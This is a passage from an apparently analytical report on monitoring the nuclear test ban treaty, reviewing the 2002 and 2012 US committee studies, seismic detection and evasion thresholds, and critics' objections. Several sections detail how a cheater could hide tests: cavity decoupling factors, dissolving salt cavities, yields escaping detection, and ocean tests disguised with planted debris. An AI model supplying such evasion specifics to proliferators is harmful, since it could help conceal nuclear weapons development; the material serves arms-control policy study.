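| 10 tons to 1–2 kt | Sometimes | Somewhat lighter, more efficient fission weapons; with difficulty, weapons of up to 1–2 kt | Compact weapons of up to 1–2 kt; part of the work on a thermonuclear primary |
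| 1–2 kt to 20 kt | Unlikely | Low-yield boosted weapons; eventually some thermonuclear ones | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 20 kt | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of both |

The safety tests check what happens if a warhead's explosive goes off by accident at one point, for instance when someone drops the warhead. American designers require that the nuclear yield in such an accident not exceed the equivalent of 2 kg of TNT. A country new to nuclear weapons might not care about this kind of safety at first. An experienced country could also use very small tests to design weapons with yields of about 10 tons, but it would need several tests, each using almost a full weapon's worth of plutonium or uranium.

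Most of the argument is about tests between 10 tons and 1–2 kt. An inexperienced country that managed to hide tests near the top of this range might, with difficulty, develop a fission weapon of 10 to 20 kt that was somewhat lighter than an untested one, but it would need repeated tests well above 1 kt to master boosting. An experienced country could partly develop a new primary, but the committee saw little use in that, because the established powers already had fully tested primaries and replacing one with a partly tested design would make them less sure of their weapons.

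The size limit does not apply if a country cheats by setting off a bomb on a small boat in the open ocean. Monitors would probably detect and locate the explosion, but governments might struggle to prove who was responsible. The committee thought that a country new to nuclear weapons might try this once, to check an implosion bomb before deploying it. It pointed out that the country couldn't be sure of going unidentified, because intelligence agencies might track the ship, intercept messages about the test or recognise the type of bomb from its debris.

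### Russia and China

Russia had reasons to want more tests. Some members of its weapons establishment had publicly called for thousands of new battlefield weapons with yields of perhaps 10 to 100 tons. Russia also rebuilt its warheads every ten years, which was expensive, and might have preferred designs that lasted longer. Developing those designs would probably have required tests above 10 kt, which it couldn't have hidden.

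Russia could do some work on a new primary with hidden tests in a place with suitable salt. Testing that primary with a secondary would require much larger explosions, and the finished weapon would perform much like those Russia already had. The committee accepted, however, that Russia could fully develop small battlefield weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt in secret. It could test a 10-ton weapon in a cavity even at Novaya Zemlya, or inside a steel container that sent no shock into the ground.

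The committee said such a weapon wouldn't matter much. Russia could make a 10-ton weapon by modifying an existing 300-ton one, it said, and this wouldn't affect the United States. But the committee had also said that Russia would find it hard to trust the yield of a new 10 to 100 ton design without testing it, and hidden tests would remove that difficulty. Its case on small battlefield weapons therefore rested on the claim that they posed no new threat to the United States, which critics later disputed.

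The conclusion about Russia's long-range forces barely depends on monitoring. The committee thought that even unrestricted Russian testing would do little direct harm to American security, because Russia could already do so much damage with its existing weapons. It worried more that open Russian tests would encourage other countries, especially Russia's neighbours, to acquire nuclear weapons.

China had more to gain from testing. It had about 20 intercontinental missiles in fixed sites, and the committee could easily imagine changes that would worry the United States, such as a larger force of mobile missiles with several warheads each. Open testing might give China lighter warheads and make such a force easier to build. Tests of 1 or 2 kt wouldn't be enough to develop a new warhead, and a 10 kt test muffled by the full factor of 70 would still give a signal far above the detection threshold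 at China's test site. The treaty would therefore keep China from making useful advances, and the committee thought China couldn't make them by cheating.

It was less clear how much the treaty would prevent. The committee pointed out that China could expand its force considerably, and put several warheads on some missiles, using designs it had already tested. Shalikashvili saw the treaty as more of a restriction, because he thought it would make it harder for China to fit multiple warheads to a mobile missile. The two views are compatible, since an older, heavier warhead is easier to fit on a large missile in a silo than on a small mobile one.

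Either country might also cheat just to check that its existing warheads still worked. The committee argued that this might be less threatening than the alternatives. If Russia lost confidence in its warheads, it might build more of them, or leave the treaty and test openly. Secret reliability tests would threaten the United States directly only if obeying the ban was letting American warheads decay. The committee didn't expect that as long as the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, got enough money and spent it on the right things.

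### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan had tested a few weapons in 1998 and neither had signed the treaty, so cheating by them was hypothetical. Additional tests could improve their weapons far more than the same number would improve Russia's or China's. If testing resumed, India could develop a thermonuclear weapon small enough for its missiles. Experts doubted India's claim that it had already tested a true thermonuclear weapon. Pakistan could develop boosted weapons and perhaps use plutonium from a new reactor that produced about 15 kg a year. Each country's tests would also put pressure on the other, and Indian tests might lead China to resume testing.

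The committee thought that, under the treaty, India might be able to hide a muffled test of up to about 1 kt. Pakistan is much smaller, so its tests would be nearer a border and harder to hide. With 1 kt tests, either country could check the safety of its warheads and perhaps, with difficulty, confirm that a low-yield weapon works, but it couldn't develop boosted or thermonuclear weapons.

On 13 May 1998, two days after a larger test, India announced two more, both below 1 kt. Regional stations that had recorded strong signals on 11 May recorded nothing from the later tests, so any signal must have been at least 500 times weaker. The committee saw no sign that India had tried to conceal the tests. It thought the network could have detected a very small Indian test if one had really happened, but a missing signal isn't enough to tell whether the tests were tiny, failed or never took place.

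### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

None of these three countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 2002. As members of the NPT they weren't allowed to have one, so building one would break that treaty whether they tested it or not. If they could get enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they could build heavy fission weapons without testing. The committee noted that an ordinary Scud missile could carry 1,000 kg for 300 km. The lighter untested bombs it thought possible would weigh 1,000 to 2,000 pounds (about 450 to 900 kg), which is within that limit. Ships, trucks and transport aircraft could carry heavier bombs.

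North Korea would struggle to hide a useful test. It has no suitable salt, so it would have to dig a cavity in hard rock, which would probably leak. A 1 kt test muffled by a factor of 70 would still look like an explosion of about 15 tons, which the committee thought a modestly expanded network could readily detect. North Korea might work towards a weapon of a few kilotons with smaller tests, but it would need more of them as their size decreased.

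Iran and Iraq had better conditions for cheating. They have salt deposits, frequent earthquakes that can obscure an explosion, and rock that weakens seismic waves. If either could build a salt cavity, it might try a test of 1 or 2 kt. A successful test would lead to a somewhat lighter fission weapon, easier to fit on a missile or military aircraft. The committee acknowledged that this could complicate American planning for a war like the 1991 Gulf War. The military gain was real, but much smaller than the gain from boosting.

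The damage in the Middle East would come mainly from Iran or Iraq getting nuclear weapons at all. The committee expected that Israel would see its survival at risk and might attack first, and that Iran or Iraq would seek weapons if the other had them. A test ban can't prevent this, because a country can get a usable bomb without testing. This supports the significance argument, since hidden tests would add little to the danger, but it also means the treaty prevents less.

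### Why the best cheaters had the least to gain

According to the committee's country assessments, the countries best able to hide tests already had tested arsenals, while those that could gain most from testing were the least able to hide it.

Experience explains much of this, because it helps a country dig a cavity that doesn't leak, design a device that reliably gives a small yield, and learn something useful from a very small explosion. A newcomer would have reason to fear a larger explosion than planned. It could work up from smaller tests, but each would use scarce plutonium or uranium and add to the risk of discovery. The committee thought that a newcomer who wanted to keep the risk low would probably stay at or below 100 tons, where it could learn little.

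The pattern has exceptions. The committee said that help from an experienced country could reduce the number of tests a newcomer needed and make them easier to hide. A country with someone else's blueprints might need only one test, though a full-yield test would probably be too large to conceal. The committee didn't estimate how likely such help was. India doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since it had a large territory, some experience and a great deal to gain. The committee's conclusion about India depended on its yield estimates, because a country that could hide 5 kt instead of 1 kt would have had a much better chance of developing boosted weapons.

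### What the committee assumed

The committee's conclusions about monitoring depended on a complete and properly funded IMS, but in January 2002 only 29 of the 80 planned air-sampling stations were operating. The gap was important because one of the committee's main reasons for rejecting the 7 kt limit was that large muffled explosions would probably leak. American intelligence could catch some leaks without the IMS.

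The study's seismic estimates used only the 50 main stations. Another 120 auxiliary stations were to send data only on request. If analysts also searched the auxiliary stations' data continuously, the detection threshold in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa would fall by about 0.25 magnitude units, cutting the smallest detectable yield nearly in half. In Iran, that yield would fall from about 60 tons to 20.

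The committee's confidence in the American stockpile was also open to dispute. According to Physics Today, the Bush administration's classified review of nuclear policy concluded that the United States might have to resume testing to keep its warheads reliable. If that was right, Russia or China could gain an advantage by secretly testing for reliability while the United States obeyed the treaty.

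Finally, the committee assumed that the United States was the world's leading military power, with dominant conventional forces and a mature nuclear arsenal. It saw the main danger as more countries getting nuclear weapons and using them to limit American freedom of action. Improvements to existing Russian and Chinese weapons looked minor from that position, but a government in a country bordering Russia might have judged a new 1 kt battlefield weapon differently. The assessment of China also relied on its small force. The committee saw little reason for China to develop a warhead that could destroy hardened missile silos, because China had far too few strategic weapons to attack a significant fraction of the American ones.

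## The National Research Council study of 2012

In 2009 the Obama administration said it would ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to update the 2002 study. A new committee of the National Research Council, the academy's operating arm, published its report on 30 March 2012. The report covered the American stockpile, the monitoring of foreign tests, what it would take to sustain both, and what other countries could gain from testing secretly or openly.

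By 2012 the monitoring system largely existed. The number of IMS stations that had passed the technical checks certifying their data as trustworthy rose from three in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011. The 2002 committee had calculated how well the unfinished seismic network would eventually perform. The 2012 committee had operating experience from 38 of the main stations and found that they performed much as calculated. Seismologists had also readily detected and located North Korea's nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009. The 2012 committee described the capabilities of the American national system only in a classified version of its report, so the published figures, which use the IMS and open scientific networks, probably understate what the United States could detect.

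### Testing at a third of the detectable yield

The committee's main advance was to look at detection from the cheater's side. It set the evasion threshold, where a test has a 90 percent chance of escaping, beside the usual detection threshold for Asia, Europe and North Africa:

| Chance that the main IMS stations detect the test | Chance of escaping them | Yield where seismic waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly |
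|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 90 tons | 220 tons |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 35 tons | 90 tons |

These yields are for fully coupled explosions in hard rock. The magnitude in the second row is about 0.4 lower than in the first, so the signal and the yield are both about 2.5 times smaller (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). The committee rounded this to about a factor of three.

Pierce Corden, who reviewed the study in 2013, thought that giving both probabilities corrected a common misunderstanding, since people who cite a single threshold tend to imply that monitors detect nothing below it. A cheater who tests below the threshold still runs some risk of detection by the seismic network, and a further risk from other surveillance that nobody can express as a probability.

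The 90 percent chance of escape is also less reassuring to an evader than it sounds, because the committee counted a test as detected only if at least three main stations recorded it, the number needed to locate it. A test that fell short of this threshold might still be recorded by one or two stations. The National Research Council noted that seismologists can sometimes identify a small explosion from only one or two stations that are close enough. Someone who already suspected a particular site could use such a recording.

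Repeated testing further lowers the odds of escaping detection, to 81 percent for two tests and 73 percent for three. Nuclear powers have historically needed several tests to trust a new weapon.

But a cheater can restore the odds of hiding the tests by reducing the yield slightly. Suppose the chance of detection follows a normal curve through the committee's two points, 10 percent at magnitude 3.0 and 90 percent at magnitude 3.4. To have a 90 percent chance of hiding all three tests, the cheater would have to cut the yield of each from 35 tons to about 29, or to about 25 for ten tests. Seismic detection therefore doesn't make a long series of small tests much harder to hide than a single one, unless the tester needs the full yield.

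Repetition matters more for risks that don't fall so quickly with yield, such as a worker talking, a satellite photographing the site, or radioactive gas leaking. The National Research Council found that in at least half of tests near 1 kt or larger, even by experienced testers, xenon gas might be detectable off the site. Suppose that a cheater has a 90 percent chance of escaping the seismic network and an even chance of avoiding a leak that gives the test away. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is 45 percent for one test and about 9 percent for three. A test in a cavity could be more likely to leak, because the explosion doesn't melt the surrounding rock and seal its cracks.

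### How much yield a cavity can hide

A cheater who tests in a cavity can multiply these yields by the decoupling factor. The committee used a factor of 70 for salt, based on the 380-ton Sterling test, and 20 to 40 for hard rock, based only on chemical explosions of a few pounds to about 10 tons. For explosions above 1 kt, the evidence supported a factor of only 10 to 20. The table below gives the committee's results for the networks of 2010. Regional stations are those within about 1,600 km of the test.

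| Stations and region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Fully coupled yield | Yield in a salt cavity (factor 70) | Yield in a hard-rock cavity (factor 20–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 10 percent | 2.2 | 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt |
| Regional stations | 90 percent | 2.8 | 20 tons | 1.6 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt |
| Distant stations; Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10 percent | 3.0 | 40 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt |
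| Distant stations; Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 90 percent | 3.4 | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt |
| Distant stations; rest of the world | 10 percent | 3.4 | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.8–3.6 kt |
| Distant stations; rest of the world | 90 percent | 3.8 | 200 tons | 16 kt | 4–9 kt |

The committee's text mistakenly gives 90 tons as the "fully decoupled" yield that a cheater could hide from the global network with a 90 percent chance of success, but the table shows that 90 tons is the fully coupled yield. Taken literally, the text implies that even a test in a cavity would have to stay below 90 tons, which understates the yield a cavity can hide by a factor of 20 to 70.

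The committee judged that a cheater would plan around the 10 percent rows. If only distant stations were monitoring, a cheater in Russia with a suitable salt cavity could in principle set off 2.5 kt with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. Adding regional stations lowers that to 0.4 kt. This is the basis for Finding 4-6, that a cheater in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt, even in a cavity that fully muffles the explosion, to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent. The finding assumes well-calibrated regional stations and a good understanding of the background of earthquakes and mine blasts.

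In a tectonically active region, the same magnitude can correspond to about four times the yield, according to a note to the committee's table. A magnitude that indicates 0.4 kt elsewhere could therefore indicate 1.6 kt there, which is over the limit. Iran has salt deposits and poor seismic propagation, so the case isn't purely theoretical, although a cheater there would need the decoupling factor of 70 to hold at four times the yield of the Sterling test.

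#### Why the factor of 70 is doubtful

Physicists have a poor record of predicting decoupling. Just before the Sterling test, a computer calculation gave a decoupling factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. Modellers later adjusted their codes to match Sterling and applied them to the 1976 Soviet test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The codes gave factors of 50 to 65, but distant stations had measured only 12 to 15.

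An error like that could expose a cheater. A cheater who wanted a signal equivalent to 35 tons and trusted a predicted factor of 50 would test a device with a yield of 1.75 kt. If the real factor were 12, the signal would be equivalent to about 146 tons, well above the 90 tons that distant stations would detect nine times out of ten.

The Azgir result leaves open whether large explosions can be fully muffled. The device was too powerful for its cavity, which by itself reduces the muffling, and nobody has tried a multi-kiloton test in a cavity that was big enough. On this evidence, a cheater couldn't rely on a factor of 70 at such yields but might still get it.

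A cavity muffles slow vibrations much better than fast ones. For a 1 kt explosion, calculations suggest that it reduces the signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies, about 30 at 15 cycles per second and 10 at 25 cycles per second. Regional stations often record frequencies up to 20 cycles per second in most of Russia, in all of North Korea and around the Chinese and Indian test sites. For this reason too, the table's salt figures for regional stations probably overstate what a cheater could hide in these places.

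#### Finding a place to do it

The committee thought that the need for a cavity further limited the yields a country could hide. A nuclear explosion can create a cavity in salt, but the explosion has to be 14 to 20 times larger than the test the cavity will muffle. To prepare for a hidden 1 kt test, a country would first have to set off an unmuffled explosion of at least 14 kt. The Soviet Union left eight cavities that could fully muffle between 1 and about 4 kt, but all of them are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The cavities in Russia are suitable for at most 0.5 to 0.9 kt, and monitors know where they are.

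The alternative is to dissolve the salt with water. A cavity for a 1 kt explosion needs a radius of about 25 metres, which means dissolving some 65,000 cubic metres of salt. By the industry's rule of thumb, a cheater would have to pump in seven times that volume of fresh water, about 460,000 cubic metres, and then get rid of the brine. The cheater would also have to empty the cavity, because an explosion in brine is well coupled. Much deeper than about 1 km, an air-filled salt cavity tends to close up, while at shallow depths the explosion may leak. Nobody is known to have tested a nuclear device in a cavity made this way.

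Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic test site, has no thick salt, so Russia would have to use hard rock. Cooperation between the United States and Norway had lowered the detection limit at the site to 5 to 15 tons. For a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, a tester would have to keep the signal to a third of that, or about 2 to 5 tons. With the committee's highest factor for hard rock, 40, the device could yield at most 200 tons (5 × 40). The National Research Council's seismologists thought a cautious tester would assume a factor of 10 to 20, which gives a yield of 20 to 100 tons.

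The same seismologists thought that a cautious cheater wouldn't attempt a test of more than 500 tons in hard rock anywhere. This roughly matches the figure for distant stations, which is 35 tons multiplied by 10 to 20, or 350 to 700 tons.

A mine blast would hide a nuclear test less well than a cavity would. Khalturin and colleagues found in 1998 that a typical mine blast gives a seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than a single explosion of the same size. The committee thought it impractical to hide a test of more than 10 to 50 tons behind a mine blast, and concluded that this method had become less credible since 2002.

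Combining these limits in Finding 4-7, the committee thought that a cheater using a cavity or a mine blast could credibly hide a test of less than a few kilotons worldwide, and no more than a few hundred tons where monitoring is good. The worldwide figure is, if anything, looser than the 2002 committee's limit of 1 or 2 kt. It has to cover places such as the southern hemisphere, where the table gives 6.2 kt in salt, although the countries that most worried the United States are in Asia and Europe. The improvement since 2002 was mainly in well-monitored places.

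### What each yield could achieve

The committee then updated the 2002 assessment of what a cheater could learn from a test of each size. Its table assumes that no country receives designs or insights from another, and that cheaters test only where they are confident of evading detection. Experienced countries could also do everything the table lists for less experienced ones.

| Yield | Could a cheater hide it? | Less experienced countries | More experienced countries |
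|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments | The treaty allows them | Simple, heavy fission weapons; studies of how plutonium and uranium behave under pressure | Limited insight into boosted designs |
| Below 1 ton | Probably | Practice with weapons physics experiments | Safety tests; confirmation of some unboosted designs; some checks on existing warheads and computer codes |
| 1 to 100 tons | Possibly, depending on the place | Safety tests; somewhat lighter and more efficient unboosted weapons | New low-yield weapons, well below 1 kt |
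| 100 tons to 1 kt | Only with evasion, and at some risk | Better implosion weapons; confidence in certain small designs | Full tests of compact weapons of up to 1 kt; confirmation of some untested implosion designs |
| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely | First work on low-yield boosted weapons; eventually, some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kt | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of both, and advanced designs such as weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse |

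The original labels the last row as below 10 kt, which must be a misprint for above 10 kt. The row before it already covers 1 to 10 kt, the committee's text describes a table that runs up to 10 kt or greater, and a test below 10 kt can't be both impossible to conceal and likely to remain undetected.

In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the table, a newcomer can already build a deployable weapon at this stage, such as a gun-type bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The tests further down the table therefore matter only for what they add to that.

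A country new to nuclear testing gains little except practice from a test below 1 ton. An experienced country can learn much more because it can compare the result with earlier explosions and with codes already checked against them. It could confirm some unboosted designs outright. This is the only yield range in the table in which an illegal test is likely to stay hidden almost anywhere.

Between 1 and 100 tons, the chance of escaping detection depends heavily on the test's location. At Novaya Zemlya, even 15 tons in contact with the rock would probably be detected, whereas elsewhere in Russia 35 tons would have a good chance of escaping the distant stations. The committee conceded that an experienced country could develop new low-yield weapons in this range. It also said that a safety test planned to stay below 1 ton could reach this range, and so expose the country, if the device yielded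 more than its designers intended.

The yield range from 100 tons to 1 kt is the most contested. A cheater would normally need a cavity, and hiding the test would depend on the geology, the nearby stations and the cheater's skill. With tests of this size, a newcomer could work on a better implosion weapon, and an experienced country could test a complete small weapon at full yield and check some problems with its existing warheads. This agrees with the 1995 JASON finding that repeated tests of up to 500 tons would add to confidence in American warheads.

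Above 1 kt, boosted weapons become possible. Even an experienced state would be unlikely to hide a test of this size, let alone the series that a new weapon would need. The committee thought that a newcomer would only be starting work on boosting between 1 and 10 kt, and it expected full thermonuclear weapons to need tests above 10 kt. If these estimates and those for concealment are right, the most important advances therefore begin at yields above those a country can be fairly sure of hiding. The committee warned that the table oversimplifies, and that its column on concealment doesn't describe any particular network or place.

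### Hydronuclear tests

The study treated hydronuclear tests separately because remote monitors have almost no chance of detecting them. The American definition limits these tests to the equivalent of 2 kg of TNT, less than one ten-thousandth of the 35 tons that a cheater could explode with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

The American record consists of 46 tests from 1958 to 1961, 35 by Los Alamos and 11 by Livermore. After the moratorium began, the laboratories realised that some warheads already in production might not be safe in an accident. They couldn't check this with ordinary tests, so they put a reduced amount of plutonium or uranium into an otherwise nearly complete warhead, measured the result, and added more in steps. They limited the nuclear energy to the equivalent of one pound of TNT. On that basis, President Eisenhower held that these weren't nuclear weapon tests,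 so the United States once used a definition of testing that allowed a small yield. American designers considered using the method to develop weapons but never did, because full testing resumed in 1961.

Soviet scientists used hydronuclear experiments much more. Russian experts reported about 90 up to 1990, 85 of them at Semipalatinsk. Around 40 early ones, with yields of no more than about 1 kg of TNT, measured how plutonium and uranium behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything below 1 ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the official list of nuclear tests.

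In Finding 4-2, the committee judged that hydronuclear tests would have limited value for maintaining American warheads. The laboratory directors had told the committee that they would rather spend the money on computer models and other experiments, even if they were free to carry out such tests. In Finding 4-3, the committee accepted that the tests could help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its stockpile, but thought them unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities. It was unclear what China would do with them, since China apparently had no experience of the method.

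The committee said that it couldn't identify any significant advantage to a country from tests below 1 ton, which is a weaker claim than that the tests are useless. Its table lists several things that an experienced country could do with them, but the committee didn't count a confirmed unboosted design or a longer-lasting warhead as a significant advantage over the United States. A hydronuclear programme would also use up a newcomer's scarce plutonium or uranium, and intelligence agencies might discover it in other ways.

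The committee also could not establish whether Russia was still doing such tests. Public statements suggested that Russia carried out about six "non-explosive" weapons experiments a year at Novaya Zemlya. The committee thought it conceivable that some of them had released less than 1 ton of nuclear energy inside a sealed vessel. A Chinese weapons official had told two of its members that China did no hydronuclear testing, but outsiders could not check this. The committee suggested that agreements between countries to open their test sites to one another could reduce the worry about tests of up to about 1 ton. Governments would have to negotiate these agreements separately, since better seismometers would not help at such yields.

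### Strategic weapons

The significance argument rests mainly on the last two findings. In Finding 4-12, the committee judged that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the design range of their past tests "without several multi-kiloton tests". In Finding 4-13, it judged that other countries couldn't be confident in a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon without multi-kiloton tests. In both cases it thought the tests would probably be detectable, even if the country tried to hide them.

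The committee didn't say how many kilotons "multi-kiloton" meant, and the size of the safety margin depends on it. If it means 3 kt or more, the necessary tests are at least seven times as large as the 0.4 kt that a cautious cheater could hide from regional stations in a salt cavity. If there were only distant stations, the same cheater could in principle hide 2.5 kt, and the margin would almost disappear. The argument is therefore strongest where regional stations are dense. Everywhere else, it depends on the committee's doubts about large salt cavities.

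The phrase "outside the design range" means that Russia and China can still change their warheads under a test ban, as long as they stay close to designs they have tested. Finding 4-1 allows for this, and the same applies to the United States. Russia inherited the results of far more tests than China had carried out, so it has more room to make changes under the same restriction. The findings don't imply that the Russian or Chinese arsenal will stay as it is. Both countries were already building new missiles and submarines when the committee wrote.

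Both findings also depend on funding, since they assume a completed IMS and American monitoring with appropriate resources. The committee found that one of the main American research programmes on monitoring was receiving significantly less money than in past decades, even though the task had become far more complicated. It was also unsure how much priority the Air Force would give to nuclear detectors on its satellites. If a government accepted the significance argument and then let monitoring decline, one of the argument's premises would no longer hold.

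### Where the committee gave ground

The study concedes in several other findings that a country could build threatening weapons without being caught. According to Finding 4-10, a newcomer could build an unboosted weapon without any test. According to Finding 4-11, a newcomer could develop inefficient fission weapons with small hidden tests, and nuclear powers could use such tests to modernise their arsenals.

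The committee avoided calling these harmless. It said India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed a capability that was militarily significant at least in their region, after only a few tests, which they hadn't tried to conceal. This fits poorly with an argument about strategic balance. A weapon can be militarily significant to a neighbour without coming close to changing the balance with the United States, which the committee was advising.

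Low-yield tactical weapons, intended for the battlefield, raise the same problem. The committee thought that Russia could almost certainly deploy new ones based on old designs without testing, and that hidden tests might help it develop others. Such weapons might not directly threaten American territory, but they could threaten American allies, especially those bordering Russia. The committee accepted that American defence planning had to take this into account. But it argued that the United States already had, or could produce, weapons of equal or greater capability from designs it had tested, and so would not need to resume testing. An ally bordering Russia might reasonably care more about whether Russia had gained a usable weapon than about whether the United States could match it.

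The committee also thought that a country might be able to build a sophisticated weapon without a test if it received or stole a tested design. Monitoring would not protect against this, however sensitive it was, and neither would a larger yield requirement.

The committee also conceded that some countries need only one test. It thought that less experienced countries were the most likely to decide that a single multi-kiloton explosion was worth the risk, whether or not they tried to hide it. Such a country doesn't have to accept the 90 percent standard. If it accepted an even chance of detection, it could give a signal of about 56 tons instead of 35, on the normal curve used above. And a country that wants to show the world that it has a bomb, as North Korea did, has no reason to hide the test. The odds of detection that accumulate over a long programme don't protect against any of these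 cases.

The committee judged whether a hidden advance matters by asking which threats could arise without ample warning, and whether a return to American testing would reduce them. For each of the threats above, it concluded that testing wouldn't help, because the United States could respond equally well with or without the treaty. This criterion is sensible for a senator deciding whether to ratify, since under the treaty the United States gives up only the freedom to test. It is less useful for deciding how much damage a violation does, since a new weapon in the wrong hands can do great harm that American tests couldn't undo.

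If the committee was wrong and the United States did need a new type of warhead, it could withdraw from the treaty after six months' notice, but it wouldn't be ready to test by then. American policy at the time was to be able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months, and the committee thought that regulations might affect the timing more than engineering would. A government relying on withdrawal would therefore need two or three years of warning to meet Nitze's standard.

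Corden thought the committee had made a persuasive technical case for ratification, but he also noticed that the detection threshold required for effective verification had fallen over the decades, because people kept judging smaller explosions to be a potential threat. By 2012 the monitors could detect tests far below the 1 kt that the treaty's negotiators had planned for, yet the committee still had to spend several pages on explosions equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT.

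## Whether small tests matter: objections and replies, 2002 to 2018

After the Senate vote, the treaty's supporters kept publishing and its opponents wrote much less. To restore the balance, the Congressional Research Service collected new comments from people on all sides for its 2008 briefing. The opponents still had the 34 Senate votes needed to block a treaty. Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had pressed for the 1999 vote in order to defeat the treaty. In October 2007 he objected by letter when a colleague added a line supporting ratification to a defence bill, and 36 other Republican senators backed him, according to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT*.

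In May 2009 *America's Strategic Posture* gave Congress the advice on nuclear policy of a bipartisan panel of 12, the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States. The members agreed on every recommendation except one about the test ban, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CTBT Back in the Spotlight*. The chairman, William Perry, wanted the United States to ratify the treaty so that it could lead the effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. The vice-chairman, James Schlesinger, who like Perry was a former defence secretary, opposed ratification, as did about half the members. They argued that the treaty would bring American nuclear forces no substantive benefit and would create security risks, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear threats. Both sides agreed that the government should weigh the benefits, costs and risks before the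 Senate voted again.

Several commissioners and advisers who opposed the treaty then worked together on their own assessment. Bailey and Scheber (2011), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, gave the fullest statement of the objections. Kathleen Bailey had been a senior official in the US arms control agency, and Thomas Scheber had directed strike policy at the Pentagon. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) replied to the National Research Council in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, the record of a public discussion. C. Paul Robinson had directed Sandia, and John Foster, one of the 2009 commissioners, had directed Livermore.

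These critics disagreed with the two American committees about facts, such as what a 500-ton explosion can teach a designer, and about what to count as harm. Better evidence could settle whether a hidden test would help Russia build a new battlefield weapon, but not whether a new threat to one of Russia's neighbours counts as a change in the strategic balance.

### Whether American experience is a good guide

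Both committees drew on what American designers had learned from more than 1,000 tests. Bailey and Scheber thought this could mislead the committees, because designers elsewhere may work differently. Kyl had asked Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, for the lowest yield at which a country could test new designs and check old ones. Hecker believed 1 to 10 kt would be adequate for most designs. Bailey and Scheber replied that Russian warheads appear to follow a different approach. If so, Russia could check its warheads, and develop some kinds of new ones, with much smaller explosions. Bailey and Scheber were disputing the second premise of the significance argument, that advances which change the strategic balance need tests above some yield.

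Their evidence came from Don Linger, who had directed underground tests for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. While helping to close the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, Americans learned of 26 tests from the 1970s and 1980s, with reported yields below 1 kt, that nobody outside the Soviet Union had detected. Linger wrote that Soviet scientists had used them to develop a new type of very-low-yield weapon and measure its effects, which amazed the American experts.

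Linger's account suggests that a country can develop a weapon with explosions well below 1 kt. But the weapon was very small, and the National Research Council accepted a year later that an experienced country could develop such weapons with tests of 1 to 100 tons. Nothing in the account suggests that the Soviet Union developed a strategic warhead this way. The 26 tests seem to be the ones that outside seismologists later found in regional records, so a network with regional stations might detect similar tests today.

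Foster made the much stronger claim to the Congressional Research Service that tests with yields of "tons to hundreds of tons" could give high confidence that a device would work when scaled up to strategic yields. If he was right, the significance argument fails, because a cautious cheater with a good salt cavity could hide 400 tons even from regional stations. Garwin thought a 100-ton test would have little value for developing weapons and hydronuclear tests would provide little useful knowledge.

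Neither man published a calculation, and the details of warhead design are secret, so outsiders can't settle the question. Other laboratory directors gave answers closer to Garwin's than to Foster's. Hecker's range starts at 1 kt. Bruce Tarter, who ran Livermore in 1997, said that checking the tools that predict a weapon's performance takes a test of at least 500 tons. Robinson said in 1999 only that tests below 1 kt could be useful for certain types of design. Tarter's figure is still uncomfortable for the treaty's supporters, because it is barely above the 400 tons that a cheater might hide.

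Hecker's whole range would matter if a cheater could hide tests of up to 10 kt. William Leith of the US Geological Survey, whom Bailey and Scheber cited, thought this possible in salt domes with very low risk. The committee's figures don't support him. Even if the cavity weakened the signal by the full factor of 70, a 10 kt test would look like a fully coupled explosion of about 140 tons. Distant stations would probably detect an explosion of that size in most of Russia. In Iran it would fall between the evasion and detection thresholds, so a 10 kt test there could still be detected.

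Robinson's complaint about the choice of test site is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that the 2012 committee had written at length about evasion at established test sites, whereas US intelligence agencies believed that a cheater would avoid closely watched places and go somewhere remote. A senator can therefore learn little about Russia as a whole from the committee's limit of 200 tons for Novaya Zemlya. The more relevant limit is the few hundred tons that the committee gave for well-monitored places in general, which depends on how many regional stations are near the place a cheater picks.

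### When one test is enough

The fourth premise, that developing a weapon takes several tests, is weakest for a country that has received someone else's design. The 2002 committee accepted that such a country might need only one test, though that test would probably be too large to conceal.

Robert Barker, a former adviser to the defence secretary on atomic energy, thought a cheater could get round this by testing at sea, a possibility the committee had also raised. The cheater could set off the device long after its ships had gone and learn the yield from the monitoring network. As a member of the treaty organisation, it would also have access to any debris and could use it to judge how well the bomb had worked. It could also place materials near the bomb to make the debris look Israeli, Indian or American. In a longer version that the Congressional Research Service described, a country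 would start with very small tests to train its scientists and supply data for computer models. It would then use muffled tests to design a fission weapon, and one or a few ocean explosions to confirm a larger weapon.

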